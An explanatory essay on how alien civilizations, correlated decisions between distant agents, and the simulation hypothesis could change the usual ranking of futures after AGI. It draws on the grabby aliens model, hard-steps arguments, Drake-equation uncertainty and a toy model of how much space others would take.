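# How extraterrestrial civilizations, acausal trade and simulation bear on the ranking of post-AGI futures

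## How could agents beyond Earth decide what follows AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Many who study its long-run consequences expect it to lead to superintelligence, an AI or a system of AIs that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue the values its makers intend. Whether they solve it could determine what happens to Earth and to everything that machines from Earth could reach. Rankings of the possible futures usually assume that only people and machines from Earth influence the outcome.

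Agents beyond Earth could influence what follows AGI in four ways. Other civilizations might meet Earth's descendants in space, or settle the space that Earth leaves empty. Agents too far away to meet might make choices that correlate with ours because they reason as we do. And someone might be running our world as a simulation. All of this is speculative, and nobody has found a sign of life beyond Earth.

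### The space at stake

The reachable universe is the region that probes leaving Earth could ever get to. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years for travel at the speed of light and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of those in the observable universe.

Anything leaving Earth can reach only a limited region because the expansion of space is speeding up. In distances that factor out the expansion, light released at the Big Bang could travel at most 62.9 billion light years, even given infinite time, and would have covered 46.4 billion by now. Light released today could travel the remaining 16.5 billion, and light released later would cover less. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures like the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond that limit. We can still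 see light they emitted long ago, but nothing that leaves Earth now will reach them. Real probes would also be slower than light. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, probes traveling at 10% of light speed would reach a thousandth as much matter.

The region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or around three galaxies. By Ord's figures, starting a million years later would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and starting a billion years later would put 20% out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the Milky Way's neighbourhood, remain. So waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. But these limits are for "an otherwise lifeless universe". If another civilization is expanding too, it will fill galaxies while Earth waits, so a delay would lose more of them.

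The numbers also rest on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unidentified cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density forever. Recent measurements cast some doubt on this. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) finds a mild mismatch between the model and distances from the DESI galaxy survey when these are combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the model either. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes a remote possibility that the expansion eventually reverses and the universe collapses.

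How much this matters depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The standard model has w = −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion of the universe still accelerates and the reachable universe is still finite, so the same reasoning applies with different figures. If w is above −1/3, the reachable universe has no outer limit. Ord points out that a civilization that kept spreading would then eventually meet others, provided the universe is large enough and the chance of a civilization arising on a given planet is above zero.

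### Four outcomes for Earth

Four outcomes cover most of what people argue about. In aligned expansion, Earth builds superintelligence that pursues good values, and settles space. In misaligned expansion, an AI with goals its makers did not intend takes control of Earth and settles space. Extinction without a successor is the outcome in which humanity dies out and leaves no AI that settles space; a nuclear war or an engineered plague could do it. Permanent restraint is the outcome in which humanity survives and never builds superintelligence. (A pause, even a long one, is something else.)

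In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark lists twelve more specific scenarios, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Most of them fit easily into the four categories. "Conquerors", where AI gets rid of humanity, and "Zookeeper", where it keeps some people like zoo animals, count as misaligned expansion provided the AI also leaves Earth. "Self-destruction" is extinction without a successor. "1984", a surveillance state that bans the research, and "Reversion", a return to something like Amish life, are both permanent restraint. "Libertarian Utopia" and "Protector God" are candidates for aligned expansion.

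A few scenarios fit these categories badly. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence's only job is to stop anyone from building another, which leaves humanity in about the same position as restraint would. In "Descendants", AIs replace people who have come to see them as worthy heirs, and whether that counts as aligned depends on whether the people are right about them. But every agent in the scenarios comes from Earth, whether it is a human, a cyborg, an upload (a person who runs as software) or an AI.

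People who care about the long run usually rank aligned expansion far above the other outcomes, since nearly all resources lie outside the solar system and aligned expansion would put them to good use. Permanent restraint comes a distant second, and misaligned expansion and extinction without a successor roughly tie for last. The standard definition of existential risk, which Bostrom gave in 2002, is consistent with this ranking, since it describes the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of most of that life's potential. The tie for last also depends on the seldom-stated assumption that whatever Earth does not use stays empty.

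On an illustrative scale, a reachable universe full of good lives scores 100, an empty one scores 0, and permanent restraint scores 1 for what humanity does close to home. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of aligned expansion, worth 100, and a 90% chance of misaligned expansion, worth 0. Its expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is 10, well above the 1 for restraint.

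Now suppose that aliens would take half of whatever Earth left alone and use it half as well as Earth's descendants would. Restraint rises from 1 to about 26, and extinction without a successor rises from 0 to 25. The risky project stays at 10, because a misaligned AI that settles all that space leaves none for anyone else. Restraint and extinction now both rank above the project. But if the aliens would use the space only a tenth as well as Earth's descendants, restraint drops to about 6 and the project is ahead again.

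The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately sets aside aliens, simulation, trade between superintelligences and noncausal decision theories as "arcane", though he calls them relevant and important.

### Four channels

Agents beyond Earth could affect what follows AGI through physical contact, if two civilizations expand until their frontiers meet. If both set out today at the speed of light, they could reach some of the same regions if they started within 33 billion light years of each other, and a civilization that set out earlier could start farther away. A neighbour leaves a civilization less space even if nobody fights. The physicist Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilization implies some limit on one's own expansion.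 The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, fears an alien AGI that strikes first, and concludes that humanity should speed up AI as a precaution. The game behind that fear assumes the attacker loses nothing by striking, so it is weak as a forecast. But it does reveal a drawback of permanent restraint that the usual ranking leaves out, because humans without superintelligence would probably be weaker than anyone who came.

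Replacement happens when Earth's descendants don't expand and another civilization, which would have stopped at their frontier, takes galaxies they would have used. One would expect this in the model by Hanson and colleagues, where "grabby" civilizations expand fast and stop only at one another. The recovered share is the fraction of the resources Earth's descendants would have used that others would take if Earth never expanded. Replacement breaks the usual ranking's tie for last place between extinction and misaligned expansion, because extinction leaves the space open to other civilizations, while a misaligned AI's expansion closes it off. Which outcome is worse depends on what those civilizations would do with the space, compared with what the AI would do.

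Agents too far away ever to reach Earth could still matter to its choice if their decisions are correlated with Earth's. Suppose such agents face a similar choice and reason about it in much the same way. Whatever Earth's people or AIs decide is then evidence about what those agents decide. On some theories of rational choice, that evidence should count, and an option that looks slightly worse locally can be better once everyone likely to choose the same way is included. Acausal trade builds on the same idea. Agents who cannot communicate benefit each other by each acting on a prediction of what the other does.

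If the visible universe is a simulation running on a computer in a larger world, whoever controls that computer could change the simulation or switch it off, and the 20 billion galaxies might not be there to settle. Bostrom's simulation argument is the best-known reason for taking this possibility seriously. The simulators could be descendants of a species very like humanity rather than aliens in the ordinary sense.

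Contact and replacement require aliens whose probes could reach some of the same places as Earth's. Correlated decisions only require suitable agents to exist somewhere. That condition is easier to meet, since cosmologists generally think, as Ord reports, that much the same pattern of galaxies continues beyond all these horizons, perhaps without end. Simulation doesn't require aliens in the visible universe. Seeing no aliens is therefore relevant to contact and replacement, but hardly to the other two.

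### Choosing when a copy is choosing too

Whether correlated decisions should move anybody depends on an old dispute in decision theory, and a version of the prisoner's dilemma is the easiest way into it. You and an exact copy of you sit in identical rooms with no way to communicate. Each of you can either give the other 10 dollars ("cooperate") or take 1 dollar for yourself ("defect"). You care only about your own money, and so does the copy. The payoffs, yours first, are these:

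| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| You defect | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should judge a choice only by what it causes. Your choice has no effect on the other room, so the probability p that your copy cooperates is the same whatever you do. Cooperating is then worth 10p dollars to you and defecting is worth 10p + 1, so defecting is a dollar better whatever p is. Your copy reasons the same way, so you both defect and each leave with 1 dollar.

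Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should judge a choice by what you would expect if you learned you had made it. If you learn that you cooperated, you should expect that your copy did too, and that you have 10 dollars. You should expect only 1 dollar if you learn that you defected, so under EDT you cooperate.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) acknowledges that many decision theorists accept the first answer, defection, but rejects it because you do better by cooperating with an opponent who is guaranteed to act identically. A defender of CDT can reply that you don't control the copy's choice, and that defecting earns you an extra dollar whatever the copy does. A third theory, set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), also leads to cooperation here. Under this theory, an agent should ask what follows from each possible output of its decision procedure, wherever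 that procedure is running.

No alien will be an exact copy of anyone on Earth, though, so the practical question is how similar the two players must be for cooperation to make sense. Suppose the other player matches your choice with probability q, whichever choice you make. For a follower of EDT, cooperating is then worth 10q and defecting 10(1 − q) + 1, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 0.55. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a 90% match as a case where cooperation still seems prudent; with these payoffs, cooperating is then worth 9 dollars and defecting 2. At q = 0.5, your choice gives you no evidence about the other player's, and followers of both theories defect. The more each side can give the other for each dollar it gives up, the lower the threshold.

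Aliens might well be closer to the 0.5 end. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends defecting in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where neither player knows much about how the other decides. Earth's position towards a distant civilization seems much more like that case than the case of the twin. Anyone who argues that this channel matters has to say which distant agents reason like Earth's, and why.

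### What one's own existence is evidence for

How many aliens we should expect depends partly on astronomy and partly on what we infer from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), each person should reason as if they were randomly drawn from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among.

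An example from the wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption* shows how SIA and SSA differ. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates one observer if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. You know this, and you find that you exist. Under SIA, you could be any of three equally weighted possible observers, and only one of them exists if the coin lands heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2, because someone would have been in your position either way.

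Now you learn that you were the first observer created. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed tails. The probability of heads therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under SSA, and from 1/3 to 1/2 under SIA. If we replace the two observers with trillions of future people, the SSA result becomes the doomsday argument, in which finding yourself early in history is evidence that not many people will follow. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument, along with stranger conclusions.

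If one hypothesis has ten times as many civilizations at Earth's stage as another, SIA gives it ten times the weight before any astronomical evidence is considered. People who agree about all the astronomy can therefore differ a lot in their estimates of how crowded the reachable universe is.

### Better for whom?

So far the ranking has used impartial value, which counts every life that might ever exist, anywhere. Ranking by the interests of people now alive gives a different order. Bostrom calls these two perspectives impersonal and person-affecting, and analyzes the second. Suppose people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 −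 x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%.

So permanent restraint, second on the impartial ranking, looks bad on the person-affecting view, because everyone now alive would die more or less on schedule. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would allow a risk of one in three. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as a possible component of a more complex view and does not present it as correct.

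The four channels also matter differently to people now alive. Replacement does nothing for them, since a flourishing alien galaxy doesn't help a human who has died. Contact will probably come too late. Naudé mentions scientists who think humanity could meet other expanding civilizations within 500 million years, but even a 1,400-year life would cover only a tiny fraction of that time. Correlated decisions could benefit people now alive only if some distant agent can do something for them in particular. Simulators, if they exist, already run the world these people live in and could intervene during their lifetimes.

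## Why might expanding civilizations exist if the sky looks empty?

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. He meant aliens. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out the argument that grew from his question. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is roughly 100 times older than that. Any species that wanted to settle it has had plenty of time, yet we see no trace of one here. (The lack of alien radio signals is a separate matter. Most people who search for signals don't find it puzzling, because they have looked at so little.)

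Machines that can cross a galaxy can probably also reach the next one, which makes the question harder to answer. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, works out how few launches it would take to fill the universe. The calculation has three inputs: how often a galaxy launches a self-spreading wave of machines, how fast the wave travels, and the earliest date at which one could start. Let X be the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy by now. The chance that none did is e^(−X), so the share of galaxies already full is 1 − e^(−X). If we ignore the expansion of space, a wave that started t years ago at speed u has filled a sphere of radius ut. Adding up all starting dates over a period T gives

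X = (π/3) g λ u³ T⁴

where g is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and λ is the rate of launches per galaxy.

If launches began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and one galaxy in a million had ever launched a colonization wave at 10% of light speed, half the universe would be full today, after accounting for the expansion of space. Close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough, because the volume a wave fills grows with the cube of its speed. At either speed, ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of the universe. So either almost nobody launches, or others have launched and haven't yet reached our part of the universe.

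### The grabby aliens model

The best-known case for the second answer is the model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). In this model, "grabby" civilizations start at random places, spread in every direction at the same speed, visibly change whatever they occupy, and stop only where they meet each other. None can start in space that another already holds, so the early ones grow large and the late ones have only the remaining gaps to fill.

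The model has three adjustable numbers: the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, the speed at which they expand, and a power n that sets how steeply the chance of a new one rises with time. The power represents hard steps in evolution, which Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines as steps that are unlikely to happen within the time available.

The power law takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose life has to pass n hard steps in order. Once step i becomes possible it takes a_i years on average, and a_i is far longer than the T years for which the planet stays habitable. In any short stretch of time dt, the chance of the next step is then about dt/a_i, whether early or late. So every possible set of dates for the n steps has about the same probability density, 1/(a₁a₂…aₙ). Sets of n dates between 0 and T take up a volume of Tⁿ, but only one in n! of them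 has the steps in the right order. The chance of getting through all the steps in time is therefore

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁a₂…aₙ)

If three successive steps each take 500 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, the chance P that all three happen in time is (0.01)³/6, or about 1 in 6 million. On a planet that stays habitable twice as long, the chance is eight times higher, about 1 in 750,000. With six steps, doubling the time would multiply the chance by 64.

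It also follows that on the rare planets that succeed, the steps fall like n random dates put in order. The average gap between them is T/(n + 1), however hard each step was, and so is the average time left over at the end. This is how Hanson and colleagues estimate n. They take Earth's habitable period as 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those remain, which would suggest 3.9 hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which would suggest 12.5. They settle on a power of 6 as a middle value, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range, and argue that much the same law holds for whole galaxies as for single planets. (Two gaps that disagree by a factor of three are not much to go on, which is why the range is so wide.)

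They estimate how often grabby civilizations appear by treating today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations start. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual. The estimate doesn't depend on whether we actually become grabby. They think this one date fixes the rate to within about a factor of two.

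### Why fast expansion is hard to see

The estimate of speed is based on the empty sky. Ignoring cosmic expansion, light from a civilization that starts a billion light years away takes a billion years to reach us. If the civilization's frontier moves at half the speed of light, it arrives a billion years after the light does, and anyone here could watch the civilization grow during that time. That period shrinks to 110 million years at 90% of light speed and to 10 million at 99%. Once the frontier arrives, no new civilization can start here and see an empty sky.

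The faster grabby civilizations expand, the fewer places there are where we could see one, because of a selection effect. Suppose a civilization started at some past date and expands at speed s. Of all the places where it would be visible by now, a share (s/c)³ are close enough for its frontier to have reached us too, where c is the speed of light. That share is an eighth at half the speed of light and 73% at nine tenths. We know that no grabby civilization started in those places, because we would not be here if its frontier had arrived.

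We probably would have noticed an expanding civilization if one were visible. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, finds that the nearest visible region of settled galaxies would typically cover about 1% of the sky, give or take a factor of ten. Hanson and colleagues conclude that expansion speeds below about a third of light speed fit the empty sky very badly, and that grabby civilizations, if they exist, probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

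With all three numbers fitted, they estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe. Each will end up with somewhere between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and Earth's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Two of their simulated cases show how much depends on the settings:

| | Power 6, half of light speed | Power 12, three quarters of light speed |
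|---|---|---|
| A quarter of civilizations meet another within | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| Three quarters meet another within | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |
| Share of space taken when a civilization starts (middle half of cases) | 17–68% | 19–71% |
| Civilizations that can see another when they start | at least 75% | between 25% and 75% |

The bottom row counts against the slower case, because our empty sky would be unusual if at least three quarters of new civilizations could already see a neighbour. Expansion at three quarters of light speed fits better, and at that speed most meetings happen within a billion years.

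If Hanson and colleagues are about right, neighbouring civilizations will stop Earth's descendants from spreading long before the expansion of space does. Even a territory of 30 million galaxies would be under 0.2% of the 20 billion that Ord estimates are in reach.

The grabby civilizations model makes it less likely that we will find quieter aliens nearby. It assumes that each grabby civilization grows out of an ordinary one like ours, and that only one in R ordinary civilizations makes the change. Hanson and colleagues find that R must be above 10,000 before we should expect one other civilization ever to have existed in the Milky Way. To expect one to be active there now, R must be above 10 million, even if ordinary civilizations last a million years. If we are typical, 1/R is the chance that humanity becomes grabby. Someone who thinks the galaxy has had plenty of civilizations should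 therefore think that ours will almost certainly never spread far, whether because it dies out, can't expand or decides not to.

### Is humanity early?

So far the model only shows that grabby civilizations could exist without our seeing them. Hanson and colleagues also argue that they do exist, on the grounds that humanity seems to have arrived surprisingly early.

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some around 2,000 times longer. Under the power law with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce advanced life as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. Nearly all advanced life should therefore appear in the far future, around small, long-lived stars. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, and small stars are as suitable as large ones, today falls within the first 1% of arrivals in every version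 of the model tested. With six steps, today falls within about the first 11% even if no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years.

Grabby civilizations would explain why we appeared so early. If they are going to fill the universe within the next few billion years, any civilization that starts in an untouched galaxy has to appear before they finish. We should then compare our date with those of other civilizations that start in unoccupied space, and among those it is typical. This explanation works whatever kind of planet or biology advanced life needs.

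But this only helps if there is something to explain, and in an earlier set of models there hardly is. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, calculates when civilizations like ours would arrive if nobody expanded. The answer depends slightly on how often gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from deep space, set evolution back:

| Setbacks from gamma-ray bursts | Mean arrival (billion years after the Big Bang) | Standard deviation (billion years) | How early humanity is (standard deviations) |
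|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| At the rate astronomers infer | 15.6 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Unrealistically frequent in the past | 17.1 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

Olson puts the present at 13.75 billion years, so humanity is slightly early in all three versions, but not by enough to surprise anyone.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about which planets can produce intelligent life, and for how long. Olson counts only Earth-like planets, and only while they are between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. The rest of a planet's life is ignored, even if it orbits a small star and would stay habitable for a trillion years. Hanson and colleagues count such planets for as long as they stay habitable, and assume that the odds of intelligent life appearing rise steeply over that time. They acknowledge that their puzzle goes away if one nearly rules out small stars, but think this is too restrictive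 because life might develop in many ways unlike Earth's, for example on ocean worlds.

The argument from earliness therefore depends largely on whether complex life can survive around red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) start from the same arithmetic but reach a different conclusion. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years, so if its planets were as suitable as Earth, intelligent life should be at least 10,000 times more likely to arise there than around a star like the Sun. Because we don't orbit a red dwarf, they infer that something makes these planets much worse homes for complex life, perhaps flares or the way such planets keep one face towards their star. If they are right, most of the evidence from earliness disappears, and climate models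 might be able to test this.

Expanders could exist even if we lost that evidence. Olson also includes them in the models, and sets their rate by assuming that humanity arrived at the average date or somewhat late. A typical result is one new expander per billion years in a sphere 5 billion light years in radius, which holds perhaps a hundred million large galaxies. If they expand at 90% of light speed, the expected number visible to us is below one in every scenario. We should therefore expect an empty sky whether expanders are fast and this rare or do not exist at all.

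### Were the steps really hard?

The case for hard steps goes back to a 1983 argument by the physicist Carter. The time humans took to appear is within a factor of two or so of the whole period for which Earth can support them. This looks like a coincidence, because the Sun's lifetime and the pace of evolution have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter took our late arrival as a sign that intelligence is rare.

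Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this with four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. For each one, they start by treating every order of magnitude of the average waiting time as equally likely, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then update on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every transition happened in time. With two of the transitions, they end up over 90% confident that a planet like Earth has less than a 1% chance of developing intelligent life, and with three or four, they are 99% confident.

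Much of this result depends on the team's starting assumptions. Fossils can show that a transition was not very quick, but they can't distinguish an average wait of a trillion years from one of a million trillion, because both predict the same record after the correction. In the version with three transitions, the team would have to assume that each average wait is at most about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than 10% chance of arising on a given planet. They think such a cap is unreasonable, because some transitions may have needed a rare combination of many separate accidents. Finding a second, unrelated origin of life would change the answer much more. Multicellular life evolved over 40 times, so they don't think multicellularity in general was astronomically rare.

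Mills and colleagues think Carter was too quick to dismiss the possibility that evolution is fairly fast once conditions allow it, and that for most of Earth's history they didn't. Humans need plenty of oxygen, for example, and the air has held enough for only the last 800 million years or so. On this view, we appeared late because Earth became suitable for creatures like us late, and luck had little to do with it. They accept that the usual five candidates for hard steps (life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, humans) look evenly spaced, about 0.84 billion years apart, much as hard steps would be. But the case for calling these steps improbable rests mostly on the fact that each seems to have happened only once, and they argue that this can have other causes. For instance, a trait may look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. They present their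 account as a testable rival to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version in which land animals and then intelligence had to wait for oxygen. Quick transitions became more plausible, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence is below one in a trillion. That result again reflects the very long waits allowed by their starting assumptions, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects those assumptions. Their better reply is that a rival theory has to explain the delays before complex cells and the other early transitions, as well as the delay before humans. Mills and colleagues propose such an explanation, in which a series of windows opened one after another.

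If Mills and colleagues are right, the grabby aliens model loses its steep power law. The case for our being early also weakens, because extra time adds little to the chance of intelligence on a planet around a long-lived star once its windows have opened. Fermi's question gets harder too. Intelligence would be likely on planets like Earth, so there should be far more civilizations, yet by Kipping's figures hardly any of them can ever have launched an expanding wave. Kipping's model contains no hard steps, so those figures hold whether or not Mills and colleagues are right.

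### How likely is an empty universe?

The sky may look empty because there is nobody else. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we should never have been confident that other civilizations exist. People usually estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life, and so on) and by how long civilizations last. They tend to put in a single best guess for each factor, which is a serious mistake when the factors are this uncertain.

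"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a made-up example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and all we know is that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none is around 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, a few low draws can make civilizations much rarer, and the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time.

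The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor in the Drake equation. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a distribution for its rate with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on a generous one origin per habitable planet. The average number of civilizations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the lack of detections raises these chances to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures are based on searches of nearby stars, which hardly change the estimates, and the high figures on the apparent absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy.

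One could object to a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, but a milder version of the result holds without it. Randomly recombining other researchers' published guesses gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

Uncertainty this wide is a problem for the grabby aliens model too. By Kipping's figures, if civilizations expand at close to light speed, the universe goes from 1% full to 99.9% full as the share of galaxies that launch one rises from about one in 70 billion to one in 100 million. That 700-fold range is narrow for anyone whose uncertainty covers dozens of orders of magnitude. Without some further reason to expect a partly full universe, they would put most of their probability on one that is almost completely full or almost completely empty.

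The self-indication assumption (SIA) would give us a reason to think expanding civilizations exist, because it favours theories with more observers like us. Kipping supposes that civilizations like ours arise in proportion to the launch rate λ. The number in untouched space is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant. This number is small when λ is very low, because few civilizations arise, and when λ is very high, because little untouched space remains. It peaks at λ = 1/k, when 63% of the universe is full. The argument is rough, but its figure is not far from the 40 to 50% that Hanson and colleagues reach by a different method. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is almost no evidence about how full the universe is, since even a universe that was 99.9% full would have untouched places where observers like us would live. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that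 SIA would overturn their conclusion, but they resist it because it would also favour any bizarre theory with enough observers.

Whether Earth's descendants have other civilizations to meet may depend as much on this dispute as on anything astronomers measure. If the observable universe holds no other civilizations and none appear later, neither contact nor replacement can happen.

### Searching galaxies for waste heat

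Any civilization that uses energy gives off heat. If one surrounded many of its galaxy's stars with solar collectors (Dyson spheres), the galaxy would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for this in 129 nearby galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's light in 24 wavelength bands as a mixture of stars, dust and hot matter around a central black hole, then checked whether adding collectors to the model improved the fit. They tested the method on artificial signals added to the data and found that it could detect collectors taking 4–5% of the starlight in old, inactive galaxies. The threshold was about 20% in spirals that are still forming stars, because dust there also glows in the infrared.

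Models with starlight collectors did not fit any of the 129 galaxies better than models without them. The team conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have collectors that capture a quarter of their starlight.

Other searches covered more galaxies in less depth. One in 2015 covered about 100,000, but could only have detected civilizations using more than half of their galaxy's light. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts upper limits of about 2–3% on that share for some 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues criticise those limits because the analysis assumes a standard brightness for every galaxy's stars and leaves out the galaxies that are brightest in the infrared, which might include a real case.

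These results are only weak evidence against grabby civilizations, because most of the galaxies surveyed are too close. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, puts the likely distance to an expanding civilization at around a billion light years. A civilization that started 100 million light years away and expanded at three quarters of light speed would be visible for only about 33 million years before it reached us, so we would be very unlikely to see it in that window. Surveys of nearby galaxies are a much better test for civilizations that expand slowly, or that fill one galaxy and stop. Olson thinks the 2015 search probably rules out slow expansion in scenarios where humanity arrived very late.

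The changes might also be too subtle for us to have noticed so far. Hanson and colleagues point out that in that case we can't infer from the empty sky how fast civilizations expand. Expansion could be slower, and astronomers might find long circular arcs across the sky where settled regions end.

### Quiet expansion and waiting for the cold

Machines might also spread without building anything large enough to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once AI can run industry in space, sending out small probes takes so few resources and is so useful that at least some civilizations would do it. The probes would observe, keep archives, and perhaps preserve living things. They would copy themselves slowly or only in part. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre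 of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather in well under a day. It would cross the galaxy's disk in about 10 million years. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to every star system within 100 light years.

Quietness alone does not resolve Fermi's question, since quiet probes should have reached the Solar System too. Ivliev accepts this and concludes that no old, stable civilization with such technology arose close enough to reach us. That conclusion seems premature, because nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to rule out a few dormant, suitcase-sized objects.

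Quiet expansion would weaken the argument from earliness. If the probes leave planets alone, new civilizations can keep arising after the probes arrive, so they face no deadline. Quiet expanders would also leave most of the energy in their galaxies unused, so they might take little of what Earth's descendants would have used. But quiet expansion explains the empty sky only if every expander is quiet, and a single loud one could fill a large part of the universe. Kipping notes that other researchers distrust any answer to the Fermi paradox that needs all civilizations to behave alike.

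A civilization might also be inactive because it is aestivating, which means waiting for the universe to cool. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a civilization that wanted to do as much computing as possible might settle a region early, store its energy, and wait many billions of years before using it. Stars would waste energy during the wait, so the civilization would have reason to put them out or take them apart, which astronomers might notice. It would also have to keep others from moving in. Earth's descendants could therefore reach galaxies that looked empty but were already claimed.

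## How much of Earth's share of space would others take?

The recovered share measures how much of what Earth's descendants would have used would go to other civilizations if Earth never expanded. At 0%, everything Earth leaves alone stays empty. At 100%, all of it gets used anyway, and Earth's choice only affects who uses it. (Whether aliens would use it well is a separate question.)

### Why the number of civilizations is not enough

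In a simple model, Earth and some other civilizations send out probes on the same day and at the same speed, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. The farthest that Earth's probes could ever get is one unit of distance, so each civilization alone would fill a sphere one unit in radius. Where two spheres overlap, the border runs halfway between the two starting points.

A single neighbour one unit away gets to 16% of Earth's sphere first, which leaves Earth's descendants 84%. If they stay at home, the neighbour carries on past the halfway line and takes a second slice, the same size as the first. That is 16 parts out of 84, a recovered share of 19%. More neighbours at the same distance change the result quickly:

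| Neighbours, each one unit away | Space Earth's descendants reach first | Space only they could ever reach | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One | 84% | 69% | 19% |
| Two, on opposite sides | 69% | 38% | 45% |
| Six, evenly spaced all round | 24% | 0% | 100% |

With sixty neighbours, Earth's descendants would get far less than 24%, but the recovered share couldn't go any higher. In a universe with a trillion civilizations, the recovered share would be zero if all of them started more than two units away. How many civilizations start within range of the same galaxies, and roughly where and when they start, therefore matters far more than the total number.

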